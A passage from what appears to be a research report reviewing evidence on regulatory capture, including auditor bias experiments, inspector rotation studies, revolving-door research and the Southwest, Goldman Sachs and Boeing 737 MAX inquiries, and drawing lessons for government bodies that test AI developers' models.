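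In a bribery game, rotating officials cut bribes by 44 per cent and harmful decisions by 67 per cent. Firms offered less, and officials who were offered a bribe were less likely to reciprocate. This wasn't a single randomised trial, because the fixed pairs came from an earlier run of the same game, but Abbink's published article, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, reaches the same conclusion.

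In later experiments, rotation reduced corrupt behaviour by officials but had mixed effects on firms. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (Špalek, 2020), officials committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation made no difference to the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries were less likely to return a favour to a stranger, and that German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes.

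Officials in Abbink's game need no knowledge of the firm to decide well, so rotating them loses no expertise. Abbink acknowledges that the experiment leaves out retraining and lost familiarity. An inspector who knew from experience which factories in Gujarat to visit would lose some of that advantage by moving to another district. A laboratory result about bribery therefore can't settle how often a monitor should rotate its staff.

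### Bias that auditors don't notice

Unlike an official who knowingly accepts a bribe in Abbink's game, auditors may come to favour a client without noticing it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) called this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and proposed it to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

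Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half of the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those in the first group approved the company's accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the second. This difference appeared even though the auditors had nothing to gain and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. Because the cases had no agreed answer, the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth.

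In a second experiment, the researchers put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each made up of a buyer and a seller of a company and their two advisers, one for each side. A panel of eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, which served as the benchmark. After advising their clients, the advisers gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, with a cash bonus for getting close to the professors' figure.

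The sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Both groups knew that their role had affected their valuation but badly underestimated how much. The sellers' advisers thought it had raised theirs by about $0.9 million and the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million, which together accounts for only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

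Moore and colleagues expected the bias to grow with the money at stake, so they paid some advisers a flat fee, some according to the client's profit, and some with the prospect of further work. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. In a third experiment, all advisers received a flat fee. The bias appeared again, and a few minutes of friendly conversation with the client did not significantly increase it. However, each experiment spread 56 advisers over six conditions, so it could easily have missed moderate effects. The results suggest that a flat fee didn't remove the bias, but they don't establish that money and friendship are harmless.

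These advisers had also argued for one side before anyone asked them to be impartial, which a government tester normally wouldn't do. The results apply more directly to an outside evaluator who helps a developer improve its safety case and then has to judge it.

Bazerman and two co-authors had already argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1997, that being hired, paid and sometimes fired by the client threatens an auditor's judgement. The Gujarat results do not clearly contradict the bleaker versions of this argument. The right incentives made auditors there much more truthful, but the new rules also meant that the auditor no longer worked for the factory. A pollution reading also leaves less room for honest self-deception than an estimate of a company's value does. Paying for accuracy can discourage people from inventing numbers,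 but it may do little to correct those who already believe they are accurate.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't reliably reduce bias. Cain and colleagues found in 2005 and 2011 that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict than when they didn't. Sah repeated the main 2011 study and got the same result for advisers, although her 2018 experiments had found that disclosure reduced bias in some contexts. Review by a colleague also has limits. In an experiment described in Accounting Today's *Audit Reviews Don't Make Up for Personal Biases*, audit reviewers let a colleague's judgement sway them even when the colleague had admitted to a personal bias.

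Pressure from a client can also backfire. According to Smith School of Business' *Auditors Dilemma*, auditors under explicit pressure proposed smaller corrections to a client's accounts than those under milder, implicit pressure. But when they felt the pressure threatened their self-image as independent professionals, they proposed larger ones. A developer that openly lobbies testers might therefore benefit less than one that is simply pleasant to work with.

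### From factories to AI developers

None of these experiments involved people who evaluate AI models, but a version of the auditor study would be cheap to run. Researchers could give experienced evaluators the same test transcripts, tell half that the developer had hired them and the other half that a government had, and compare the two groups' risk ratings.

The Gujarat package would be harder to copy. It drew on 18 audit firms in its first year, so a factory couldn't predict which one it would get. AI has only a handful of leading developers and not many more capable testing teams, so random assignment would soon pair the same people again. In Abbink's experiment, each firm rotated among only three officials, but the participants didn't know this, whereas AI testers and developers would know how small their pool was.

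Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as seems likely in AI. They add that auditors in a concentrated market have stronger reasons to protect their reputation, although US experience suggests that this incentive isn't enough without oversight.

Repeat measurements worked because auditors and colleges sampled the same pollutants at the same places by the same procedure. AI testing often lacks a comparable standard procedure. Whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack can depend on how testers phrase their requests, which tools they connect and how long they keep trying, so two honest teams may disagree. A bonus for agreement could then push both teams towards methods that are unlikely to produce different results. Paying for reproducible findings, such as a particular set of prompts that gets past a safeguard, would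 make more sense if the second team can use the same version of the model.

Independent checkers for the second team may also be hard to find. The colleges in Gujarat didn't compete for the audits they checked, but the researchers still warned that checkers and auditors might begin to collude after the two-year study. In a small field, the checkers may be former colleagues of the people they check, or hope to work for the same developers.

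The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI testing is in what the firm controls. Factories in Gujarat risked closure if they failed to submit an audit. About 30 per cent of those under the new rules still submitted none in a given year, some because they had closed or claimed to be exempt, and the new rules did not clearly change that share. A government testing body depends on AI developers for access to their models but not for its fees, so paying it from a central fund would change little. The Gujarat reforms relied on auditors already having access to the factories.

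## Inspection records, surveys and interviews

An experiment can follow a few hundred factories for two years, or a roomful of students for an afternoon, while inspection records cover thousands of ordinary visits, including visits by inspectors who had come to know a site and its managers. But these inspectors were not assigned at random, so two of them may file different reports because they saw different sites. Much of the work in studying such records is ruling out that explanation.

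### Inspectors who return to the same site

In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met an international standard for working conditions. Such auditors often work for private firms that multinational companies hire to check on their suppliers.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) give the fire as an example of why buyers can't take these audits on trust. They obtained the records of 16,795 audits that one large auditing firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked each factory against a common list of rules on matters such as child labour, wages, working hours and fire safety, and found 6.5 violations on average.

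About 15 per cent of audit teams included someone who had audited the factory before. These teams recorded 4 per cent fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. Short and colleagues estimated this difference by comparing each factory only with itself and adjusting for whether the audit was its second, third or later one. They adjusted because a returning auditor always comes after an earlier audit that gave the managers a list of things to fix, so the factory could have improved in the meantime. By its third audit, a factory had about 2.2 fewer recorded violations than at its first.

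The auditing firm chose its teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, so it probably wasn't sending returning auditors to factories that it expected to do well. Short and colleagues still can't exclude some unmeasured difference, and they call for randomised field experiments. Engineering colleges repeated the auditors' checks in Gujarat, but nobody repeated the checks in this study. The newcomers may have found serious violations that returning auditors missed, or they may have cited trivial ones that a returning auditor was right to ignore.

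Who paid for the audit mattered more than whether an auditor had visited the factory before. When the factory or its agent paid, audits recorded 8 per cent fewer violations than when the buyer paid. Buyers nearly always decided who paid, and interviews suggested that they didn't base the decision on the factory's record. Unannounced audits found only slightly more violations than audits announced several weeks ahead, and the difference could have been due to chance.

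Teams also reported about 0.14 more violations for each extra course their best-trained member had taken. By that estimate, replacing a returning auditor with a newcomer who had taken two fewer courses would add about 0.3 reported violations because the auditor was new, but lose nearly as many because the auditor had less training. A small AI testing team could easily lose the benefit of rotation in the same way if it rotated people before training their replacements. Several managers in the auditing business also told Short and colleagues that sending the same person back saves time and money, because that person already knows the site and the staff.

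Inspectors can report fewer violations on return visits even if they haven't grown fond of the people they inspect. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) studied restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27 per cent more violations than those who had been there before. They considered regulatory capture as an explanation and ruled it out.

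Jin and Lee attribute the gap to two other effects. One is that restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about. If the usual inspector always checks the fridges, the fridges will be cold and the remaining problems will be elsewhere. The other is that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit. In the 2018 journal version, Jin and Lee estimate that a new inspector still reports 13 to 18 per cent more violations after adjusting for differences in inspectors' standards.

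A developer could likewise prepare for whatever a government team tested last time. The same team could still find new problems by changing its tests, but sending new people to run the old tests would do little to help.

A low violation count can mean either a clean site or a lax inspector. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) avoided this ambiguity by checking inspection results against later recalls. It used data from 2000 to 2006, covering 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device plants and 2,863 recalls of devices from those plants.

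Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017) reports that when an investigator inspected a plant for the first time, a good result predicted a 31 per cent lower risk of a recall than a poor result did. When the same investigator returned, the result no longer predicted recalls. The risk of a recall also rose with each return visit, whatever the result.

| Investigator's visit to the plant | Inspections in the data | Risk of a later recall |
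|---|---|---|
| First | 3,197 | Baseline |
| Second | 1,285 | 21% higher |
| Third | 171 | 57% higher |

There were few third visits, so the 57 per cent figure is less certain than the 21 per cent figure. But improvements at the plant don't explain the result here, because a plant that had improved should have had fewer recalls.

A more plausible alternative is that the FDA sent the same people back to riskier plants. The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* gives this some support, since plants whose devices went through the FDA's most demanding approval process tended to have investigators who knew them better. The pattern remained when Ball and colleagues adjusted for this and for each plant's recent recalls and number of products. It also remained when they allowed for differences between individual investigators. However, a recall happens only if somebody notices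 the defect. Investigators who knew a plant well might have been better at getting its staff to admit defects, which would also increase recalls.

If familiarity had made investigators more lenient, they should have given fewer bad results on return visits. The appendix shows no clear sign of this, since returning investigators gave the worst of the three possible outcomes about as often as newcomers did. Enno Siemsen, one of the researchers, suggested that familiarity may have allowed the plants to relax their standards. If so, someone who checked only the investigators' grades for favouritism would have missed the problem.

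In 73 per cent of the return visits, nobody else had inspected the plant in between. The extra recalls were associated with these back-to-back visits. When another investigator had visited in between, the risk of a recall was lower instead of higher, although this finding comes from only 423 inspections. Ball and colleagues still expect the most benefit from never sending the same investigator back. They estimate that this would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel. Nobody has tried it, so these figures are projections from past records. Alternating between two investigators might be more realistic in a field with few trained people, such as AI testing.

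The FDA normally inspected these plants every two years, so an investigator on a third visit might have been there only twice in the previous four years. AI testers who speak to the same engineers every week have far more opportunity to build ties with them, but also more opportunity to notice when something has changed.

### Bank examiners and the local economy

A monitor can also favour a firm because the firm matters to the place where the monitor works. US banking offers an unusually clean test of this. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting state-chartered banks, using the same rules and the same rating scale, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Inspections take place every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size and condition, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

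Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank as they rotated. The law fixes the rotation, so a troubled bank can't choose the gentler examiner. Federal examiners were systematically tougher. In a 2012 working paper, Agarwal and colleagues reported that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Amit Seru, a co-author, also told a Hoover Institution seminar that state examiners were more likely to upgrade a bank.

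Besides receiving different ratings, banks under federal examiners reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower returns. Having to report a bad loan makes a bank look less profitable, but it also makes the bank's accounts more accurate.

Toughness alone doesn't show that an examiner is right, since one who downgraded every bank would be useless, but later events supported the federal examiners here. In the 2013 version, Agarwal and colleagues found that the more lenient a state had been with a bank, compared with the federal examiners, the more likely the bank was to get into severe distress.

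Agarwal and colleagues changed their explanation for the leniency between versions of their paper. In 2012, they wrote that capture by the local industry and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences between states. In 2013, they instead pointed to regulators' concern for the local economy and differences in their staff and funding. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including going easy on banks in the hope of a job.

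A state examiner might avoid downgrading a bank because the bank might then lend less to local businesses. As with a minister who protects a trade deal, this is capture only if the bank brought it about. A national AI body could be lenient for a similar reason if ministers were counting on a developer for jobs or investment. Protecting the body from the developer's influence wouldn't remove this bias, but a second opinion from another country's testers might.

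The banks in the study had less than $10 billion in assets, so the results may not hold for the largest banks, which are a closer parallel to the leading AI developers.

If state examiners were lenient partly because they lacked resources, more supervision should help. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser tested this in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). The Federal Reserve supervises banks by district, and its staff spend more hours on the largest banks in each district. A bank that is among the largest in its district therefore gets more attention than an otherwise similar bank in a district with several bigger ones.

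Hirtle and colleagues compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in downturns, but they didn't grow more slowly or earn less. All three economists worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks, so they had some interest in the answer. However, they used measures from the banks' results, not supervisors' opinions of their own work.

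Supervisors who spend more hours on a bank have more opportunity to adopt its point of view. If that happened here, it didn't cancel out the benefit of the extra attention. But bank supervisors can decide for themselves to spend more time on a firm, unlike a testing body with only informal access.

### Leaving for a job in the industry

A bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can report. De Chiara and Schwarz point out that the prospect of a job can influence a regulator without any agreement, so ordinary anti-corruption measures have little to detect. The lack of an agreement also makes the revolving door hard to study, and Chicago Booth's overview of the research notes that critics of the revolving door have relied largely on anecdotes.

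Economists have tested two accounts of why firms hire former regulators. In the quid pro quo account, the job rewards leniency, so regulators who want one have reason to go easy on firms. In the "regulatory schooling" account, firms pay for knowledge of the rules, so regulators who want a job have reason to make the rules strict and complicated, because that makes their knowledge more valuable.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi traced the careers of US bank regulators through their published CVs. More regulators left for the private sector when banking was booming. Movement into and out of the agencies was also higher when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, one would expect more regulators to leave when enforcement was weak, so the results better fit the schooling account, in which banks hire regulators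 for their knowledge of the rules. The study compared states and periods, so it couldn't show whether a particular examiner was lenient toward a future employer.

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that measures of a financial firm's risk fell after it hired a former regulator. They also found little evidence that regulators had exchanged leniency in fines or enforcement for jobs. This suggests that firms hired former regulators for their expertise, and perhaps became safer as a result. But fines and enforcement actions cover only a regulator's formal acts, so they would not show whether an examiner had stopped asking awkward questions.

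Evidence from patents is less reassuring. Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. This is easier to detect in patent records than in bank records because each patent decision has a named examiner and applicant.

Surveys can ask regulators about their attitudes directly. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, analysed data from Australian nursing-home inspectors and found three separate attitudes that people might call capture:

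- Identification with the nursing-home industry.
- Sympathy with the particular problems that homes have in meeting the standards.
- A lack of toughness about enforcement.

The three attitudes were separate, so an inspector could sympathise with a home's staffing problems and still believe in strict enforcement. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Their past jobs didn't predict the other two attitudes, but hoping for a future job in the industry did.

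These two findings would support different rules. A ban on hiring former managers might make inspectors tougher, but it wouldn't affect those who identify with the industry because they hope to join it. A waiting period before inspectors could take industry jobs would address that problem, but it might put off good applicants.

It is also unclear whether inspectors grow sympathetic because they want an industry job, or want the job because they already like the industry. Their attitudes may also differ from their conduct. An inspector may sympathize with a struggling manager and still cite the home, while another who gives strict answers in a questionnaire may overlook violations during an inspection.

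An AI body would probably find it harder than a nursing-home inspectorate to avoid the revolving door, because developers employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models. A survey like Makkai and Braithwaite's would be easy to run on the body's testers, provided that neither their managers nor the developers could see individual answers.

### What AI policy experts and news reports describe

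There are no inspection records of this kind for AI, so researchers have asked people who follow AI policy what they see. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about industry influence in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favor some goals too heavily over others. Wei and colleagues then counted how many interviews identified each channel of influence.

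| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Take part in policymaking directly, for example by lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influence researchers, who then influence officials |
| Information management | 9 | Share facts selectively, withhold them or mislead |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefit when officials defer to people of higher standing |

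These numbers count the experts who mentioned a channel, and don't measure how much it changed policy. An expert can see that a company lobbied against a bill without knowing whether the bill would have passed otherwise. Several experts may also have formed their opinions from the same news stories, in which case 15 mentions are weaker evidence than 15 separate observations.

The order of the list could also be misleading. Lobbying is fairly visible, but officials seldom say that they deferred to someone because that person impressed them. Status, with seven mentions, might therefore have a stronger influence than advocacy, with 13. None of the experts came from the companies, whose staff would know more about what the companies withhold but have less reason to disclose it.

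Information management is the most important channel for a testing body with informal access. "Private threats" are also relevant, because Wei and colleagues define them to include implicit threats of negative consequences, which would cover a hint that access might end. They judged such threats less relevant to the United States and did not discuss them, so the study provides no evidence on whether developers use access to put pressure on testers.

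Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, along with independent funding and more transparency. These are sensible responses to what the experts described, but the interviews can't show whether the measures work.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to count examples of capture in news reports. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories from earlier research and media coverage. To test the list, they marked every mechanism they found in 25 articles. They then did the same with 75 articles from Reuters. They found 249 instances in the 100 articles. The most common categories were influence over public debate and what they call "elusion of law".

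That second category covers violations and disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. A company can break copyright law without influencing anyone who enforces it, so some of these instances may be ordinary lawbreaking. Counting them together with lobbying makes "capture" about as broad as the broadest definitions in the economic literature.

News reports are also a lopsided sample, because journalists cover lawsuits, donations and public statements but would rarely hear that a developer gave government testers one week with a model instead of three. Birhane and colleagues say that they don't try to measure the extent of capture, yet they urge policymakers to treat its extent as an emergency. Their count supports the claim that news articles describe many kinds of influence, but it can't show how often each kind occurs or whether it succeeds.

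Official documents provide a more direct test of the suspicion that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. US agencies often invite the public to comment before they write a rule. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments from 40 federal consultations related to AI and used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited. They checked the model's output against comments they had marked by hand.

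In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

The finding is fairly narrow. A company may provide its own data without a citation, and a method that counts citations would miss it. Anyone can submit a public comment, so other groups can answer a company's claims there, but nobody else is present to answer them in a private call between a developer and a testing team.

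### Where the studies agree and conflict

In records from factories, restaurants, device plants and banks, the findings or their usefulness depended partly on the inspector. None of these studies shows that firms deliberately caused this. Jin and Lee rejected capture as an explanation, Agarwal and colleagues came to favour local loyalty and a lack of resources as explanations, and the other two studies can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of a gradual loss of attention. A public body that waited for proof of capture before rotating staff or seeking a second opinion would probably wait too long, because monitoring can get worse for more ordinary reasons.

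The evidence is mixed on whether experience makes monitors better. Short and colleagues found that audit teams with more years in the job recorded more violations, although the gain shrank with each extra year. They note that earlier research found experienced government inspectors to be less strict. In Gujarat, letting the regulator choose which factories to visit reduced pollution far more than random visits would have. One way to reconcile these results is to suppose that knowledge of the job makes monitors better, while ties to a particular site make them worse. Rotating monitors between sites would then keep most of the benefit of experience and remove most of the harm.

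That separation is difficult in AI testing because much of what an experienced tester knows is about particular companies, such as how their models tend to fail, what their reports leave out and whom to ask.

The bank studies of the revolving door suggest that firms hire regulators for their expertise, while the patent study suggests that examiners favour future employers. The findings may differ because the researchers could observe different kinds of decisions. Bank enforcement usually involves several people and leaves a formal record only when an agency acts, whereas a patent examiner makes many individual judgements about identifiable firms. An AI tester who decides whether one developer's safeguards are adequate is arguably closer to the patent examiner, so the bank results provide only limited reassurance.

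More than half of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies manage what officials learn. Tran and colleagues found that businesses brought less evidence to public consultations than other groups did. These findings could both be true, though they seem to conflict, since a company that manages information by withholding it would have less to cite.

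## What official inquiries found in other industries

Inspection records can show that an inspector missed something, but rarely why. Official inquiries can get closer to the reason because many have the power to demand emails and minutes and to question the people involved. Inquiries into failures in aviation, banking, nuclear power and construction found few bribes. More often, they found that a monitor with good access had learned enough to act but failed to do so.

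### Southwest's missed inspections

In 1988, a large part of the fuselage of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 tore off at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, later ordered regular checks for fuselage cracks in older 737s. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered it had missed these checks on 46 aircraft. The next day, it told the FAA inspector who oversaw its maintenance.

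According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the FAA inspector should have made sure that Southwest grounded the unchecked aircraft. Instead, he encouraged the airline to use a voluntary disclosure programme, which spares airlines a penalty if they report a violation and fix its cause. Southwest then stated that it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft, but it kept flying some of them, and the inspector later admitted that he had allowed this. In the eight days after Southwest first reported the violation to the FAA, the unchecked aircraft made 1,451 flights with an estimated 145,000 passengers. Mechanics later found cracks in five of the aircraft.

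The FAA valued the programme because it brought in safety information that inspectors might not otherwise get. But the airline was supposed to fix the underlying problem in return, and the FAA kept accepting disclosures without making sure it had. Southwest violated four safety orders a total of eight times between December 2006 and mid-2008.

The inspector general blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between Southwest and the local FAA office, and weak controls that let it continue. One inspector could accept a disclosure and close the case without a manager reviewing it. The Southwest manager who handled disclosures had worked for that inspector at the FAA and joined the airline within two weeks of leaving. Since 2003, FAA headquarters had also run a customer service initiative that treated airlines, rather than passengers, as the customers. Nobody at headquarters had stepped in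 when, after 1999, inspectors failed to review Southwest's system for following safety orders.

Two inspectors in the office did object, one of whom had been raising concerns since 2003. After he spoke up about the missed checks, someone made an anonymous complaint against him. The FAA took him off his oversight duties for five months, although it never substantiated the complaint. The office manager had heard that it came from somebody at Southwest. CBS News' *FAA Whistleblower Says He Was Threatened* reports that the inspector Douglas Peters told Congress a former manager had commented on his family photographs, then warned him that his actions could put his job at risk. The inspector who had let the aircraft fly was transferred to another FAA office.

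The FAA accepted six of the inspector general's eight recommendations, including requirements that managers approve disclosures and that former inspectors wait two years before representing an airline they had inspected. It rejected the regular rotation of supervisory inspectors, saying that making families move was impractical and that the cost would be too high. The FAA estimated that moving principal inspectors every three years would cost $12 million a year, while moving all inspectors would cost $129.3 million. The larger figure is a poor argument against the recommendation, which covered only supervisors.

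The FAA also preferred a new internal reporting system to the independent office that the inspector general wanted for staff complaints. POGO's *Oberstar Pushes Stronger FAA Whistleblower Office* describes a bill to create such an office, which leaders of the House transportation committee proposed in response to the scandal. Congress eventually created the office in 2012.

A separate team appointed by the transportation secretary was more sympathetic to the FAA. Stimpson and McCabe, who both served on the team, explain its reasoning in *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (2008). Accidents had become so rare that making flying safer depended on learning about small failures that often only the people involved knew about. The team therefore wanted to keep voluntary disclosure but have officials higher up in the FAA analyse the reports for patterns. It also warned against judging an airline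 by how many problems it disclosed, since a high number could mean either poor maintenance or unusual honesty.

The team rejected compulsory rotation because detailed knowledge of an airline was too valuable to lose. It proposed that experienced managers from other FAA offices review any office whose management team had stayed together for more than three years, and any office where a few inspectors started most of the enforcement cases. Stimpson and McCabe added that neither those inspectors nor their colleagues were necessarily wrong.

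The changes did not solve the problem at Southwest. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020) again found the FAA's oversight of the airline inadequate. Southwest had carried 17.2 million passengers on 88 used 737s without confirmation that the aircraft had received all required maintenance, according to Business Insider. Claims Journal's *FAA's Oversight of Southwest Airlines Slammed by Watchdog* (2020) reports that the auditors also questioned the FAA's practice of waiving penalties for companies that reported their own problems and agreed to improve.

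Staff in the same FAA office began raising new concerns in 2018. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, wrote to the president summarising their claim that officials had knowingly let Southwest act unsafely. The FAA could not substantiate some of the allegations, which it described as very general, but it accepted all the recommendations of the 2020 audit.

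The 2008 reforms may have failed, or they may have kept things from being even worse. Either way, stricter paperwork and a waiting period for departing inspectors were not enough.

### Bank examiners at Goldman Sachs

US bank examiners can demand information that AI testers can only request. Even so, some examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worried about discouraging banks from talking to them.

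In 2009, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim could question anyone, on the condition that he keep the results secret. In a 27-page report, he described examiners who were afraid to contradict their bosses, and he described managers who watered down findings until everybody could agree. Some staff told him that supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and had therefore been slow to find problems or follow them up. One manager said he "saw the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job. Senior officials asked Beim to take that remark out, but he refused.

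The report became public only because a commission investigating the crisis released it among hundreds of other documents in 2011. Later that year, the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of compliance experience, and stationed her inside Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before her boss fired her after seven months. In 2014, the investigative news organisation ProPublica published an account of the recordings with the radio programme *This American Life*.

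In one episode, Goldman agreed to hold some shares for Banco Santander, a large Spanish bank, and return them a few years later. This made Santander's finances look stronger when European regulators wanted banks to hold more capital. Goldman emailed its New York Fed examiners about the deal on a Friday afternoon in January 2012 and completed it that Sunday. Michael Silva, who led the examiners at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady". He told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in" because he didn't want the institution to claim powers it lacked.

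The examiners questioned Goldman about the deal, but one of them afterward warned his colleagues that too much pressure might "discourage Goldman from disclosing these types of things" in the future. The law already required Goldman to answer the New York Fed's questions, but the examiners could only ask about deals they knew of, so they still valued an early email about a deal.

The recordings also covered Segarra's finding that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. A Goldman executive had told examiners that the bank had no single policy, and other compliance examiners agreed with Segarra after she presented her evidence. Silva objected that Goldman's code of conduct had a section on conflicts. He repeatedly asked her to say that the bank had a policy but needed to improve it, and fired her a week after she refused.

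Silva had some grounds for his view, since the disagreement was partly over whether a weak policy counts as a policy. Colleagues also found Segarra abrasive, and she sometimes interrupts people on the recordings. But two compliance experts who read the code for ProPublica said it fell short of the Federal Reserve's guidance. The New York Fed said it had fired Segarra only for poor performance and rejected her allegations about its supervision. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

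Dudley defended the handling of the Santander deal at a Senate Banking Committee hearing that November, published as *Regulatory Capture* (2015). His lawyers had found the deal legal, Spain's central bank had no objection, and the New York Fed had made Goldman tell Santander that the Fed hadn't approved the deal. Norbert Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, asked at the hearing whether regulators should be able to block something that follows the rules just because they dislike it. If they shouldn't, the general counsel was cautious out of respect for the law rather than deference to a bank. That defence wouldn't apply to Segarra's finding on conflicts of interest, which concerned whether Goldman had met existing guidance.

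The New York Fed had made several changes since Beim's report. Dudley said it moved examiners to another institution after three to five years, considered their willingness to speak up in performance reviews, and made them spend more time at headquarters. A committee from across the Federal Reserve now made the important decisions about large banks, and only three of its 16 members came from the New York Fed. He argued that this stopped any one person or regional Fed bank from having the final say.

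Beim told the senators that these changes hadn't gone far enough. He doubted that a committee would help much, because he had found too much consensus already. A committee can stop a single friendly official from approving everything a company does, which was the problem with Southwest's disclosures, but it can also wear down the one official who objects.

He also wanted examiners to wait three years before joining a bank they might have supervised, because the existing one-year restriction applied only to certain officials and was easy to avoid. Michel replied that long bans would leave agencies with permanent bureaucrats or force them to pay far more to attract good people. Beim answered that agencies should train professional regulators well and pay them for performance. In *Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, the Heritage Foundation criticised Beim's report more broadly for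 treating capture as a management problem and putting too much faith in regulators' ability to foresee crises.

Segarra's recordings are valuable evidence that an examiner can worry about losing a bank's goodwill even when the bank hasn't threatened to withdraw it. But they are selective, because Segarra chose when to record and journalists chose which parts to publish. They also don't show that examiners at Goldman did no good, since statistical studies have found that extra supervision makes banks safer.

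### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, a flight-control system that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The House transportation committee investigated how the FAA came to approve the aircraft, and published its final report in September 2020.

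The FAA had long delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees. They stayed on Boeing's payroll but were supposed to represent the FAA when they checked whether a design met its rules. About 1,500 people did this work at Boeing, overseen by an FAA office of around 45 staff. In principle, this gave the FAA exceptionally good access, because the people checking the aircraft worked alongside the people designing it.

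The committee found that the Boeing employees who represented the FAA often did not pass information on to the agency. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Several of these employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system, because a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. According to their notes, an employee acting for the FAA agreed.

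FAA officials later let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing that engineers had made the system much more powerful. The officials relied on Boeing to tell them what had changed, so they didn't know they needed to ask again.

In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. The agency had told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and it still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The committee blamed Boeing for hiding information and the FAA for failing in its oversight. It also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions.

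In December 2020, Congress restored the FAA's power to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and banned managers from interfering with their work. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation had made interference less likely but still left room for retaliation, for example through the company's decisions about these employees' pay.

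### A regulator that knew less than the operator

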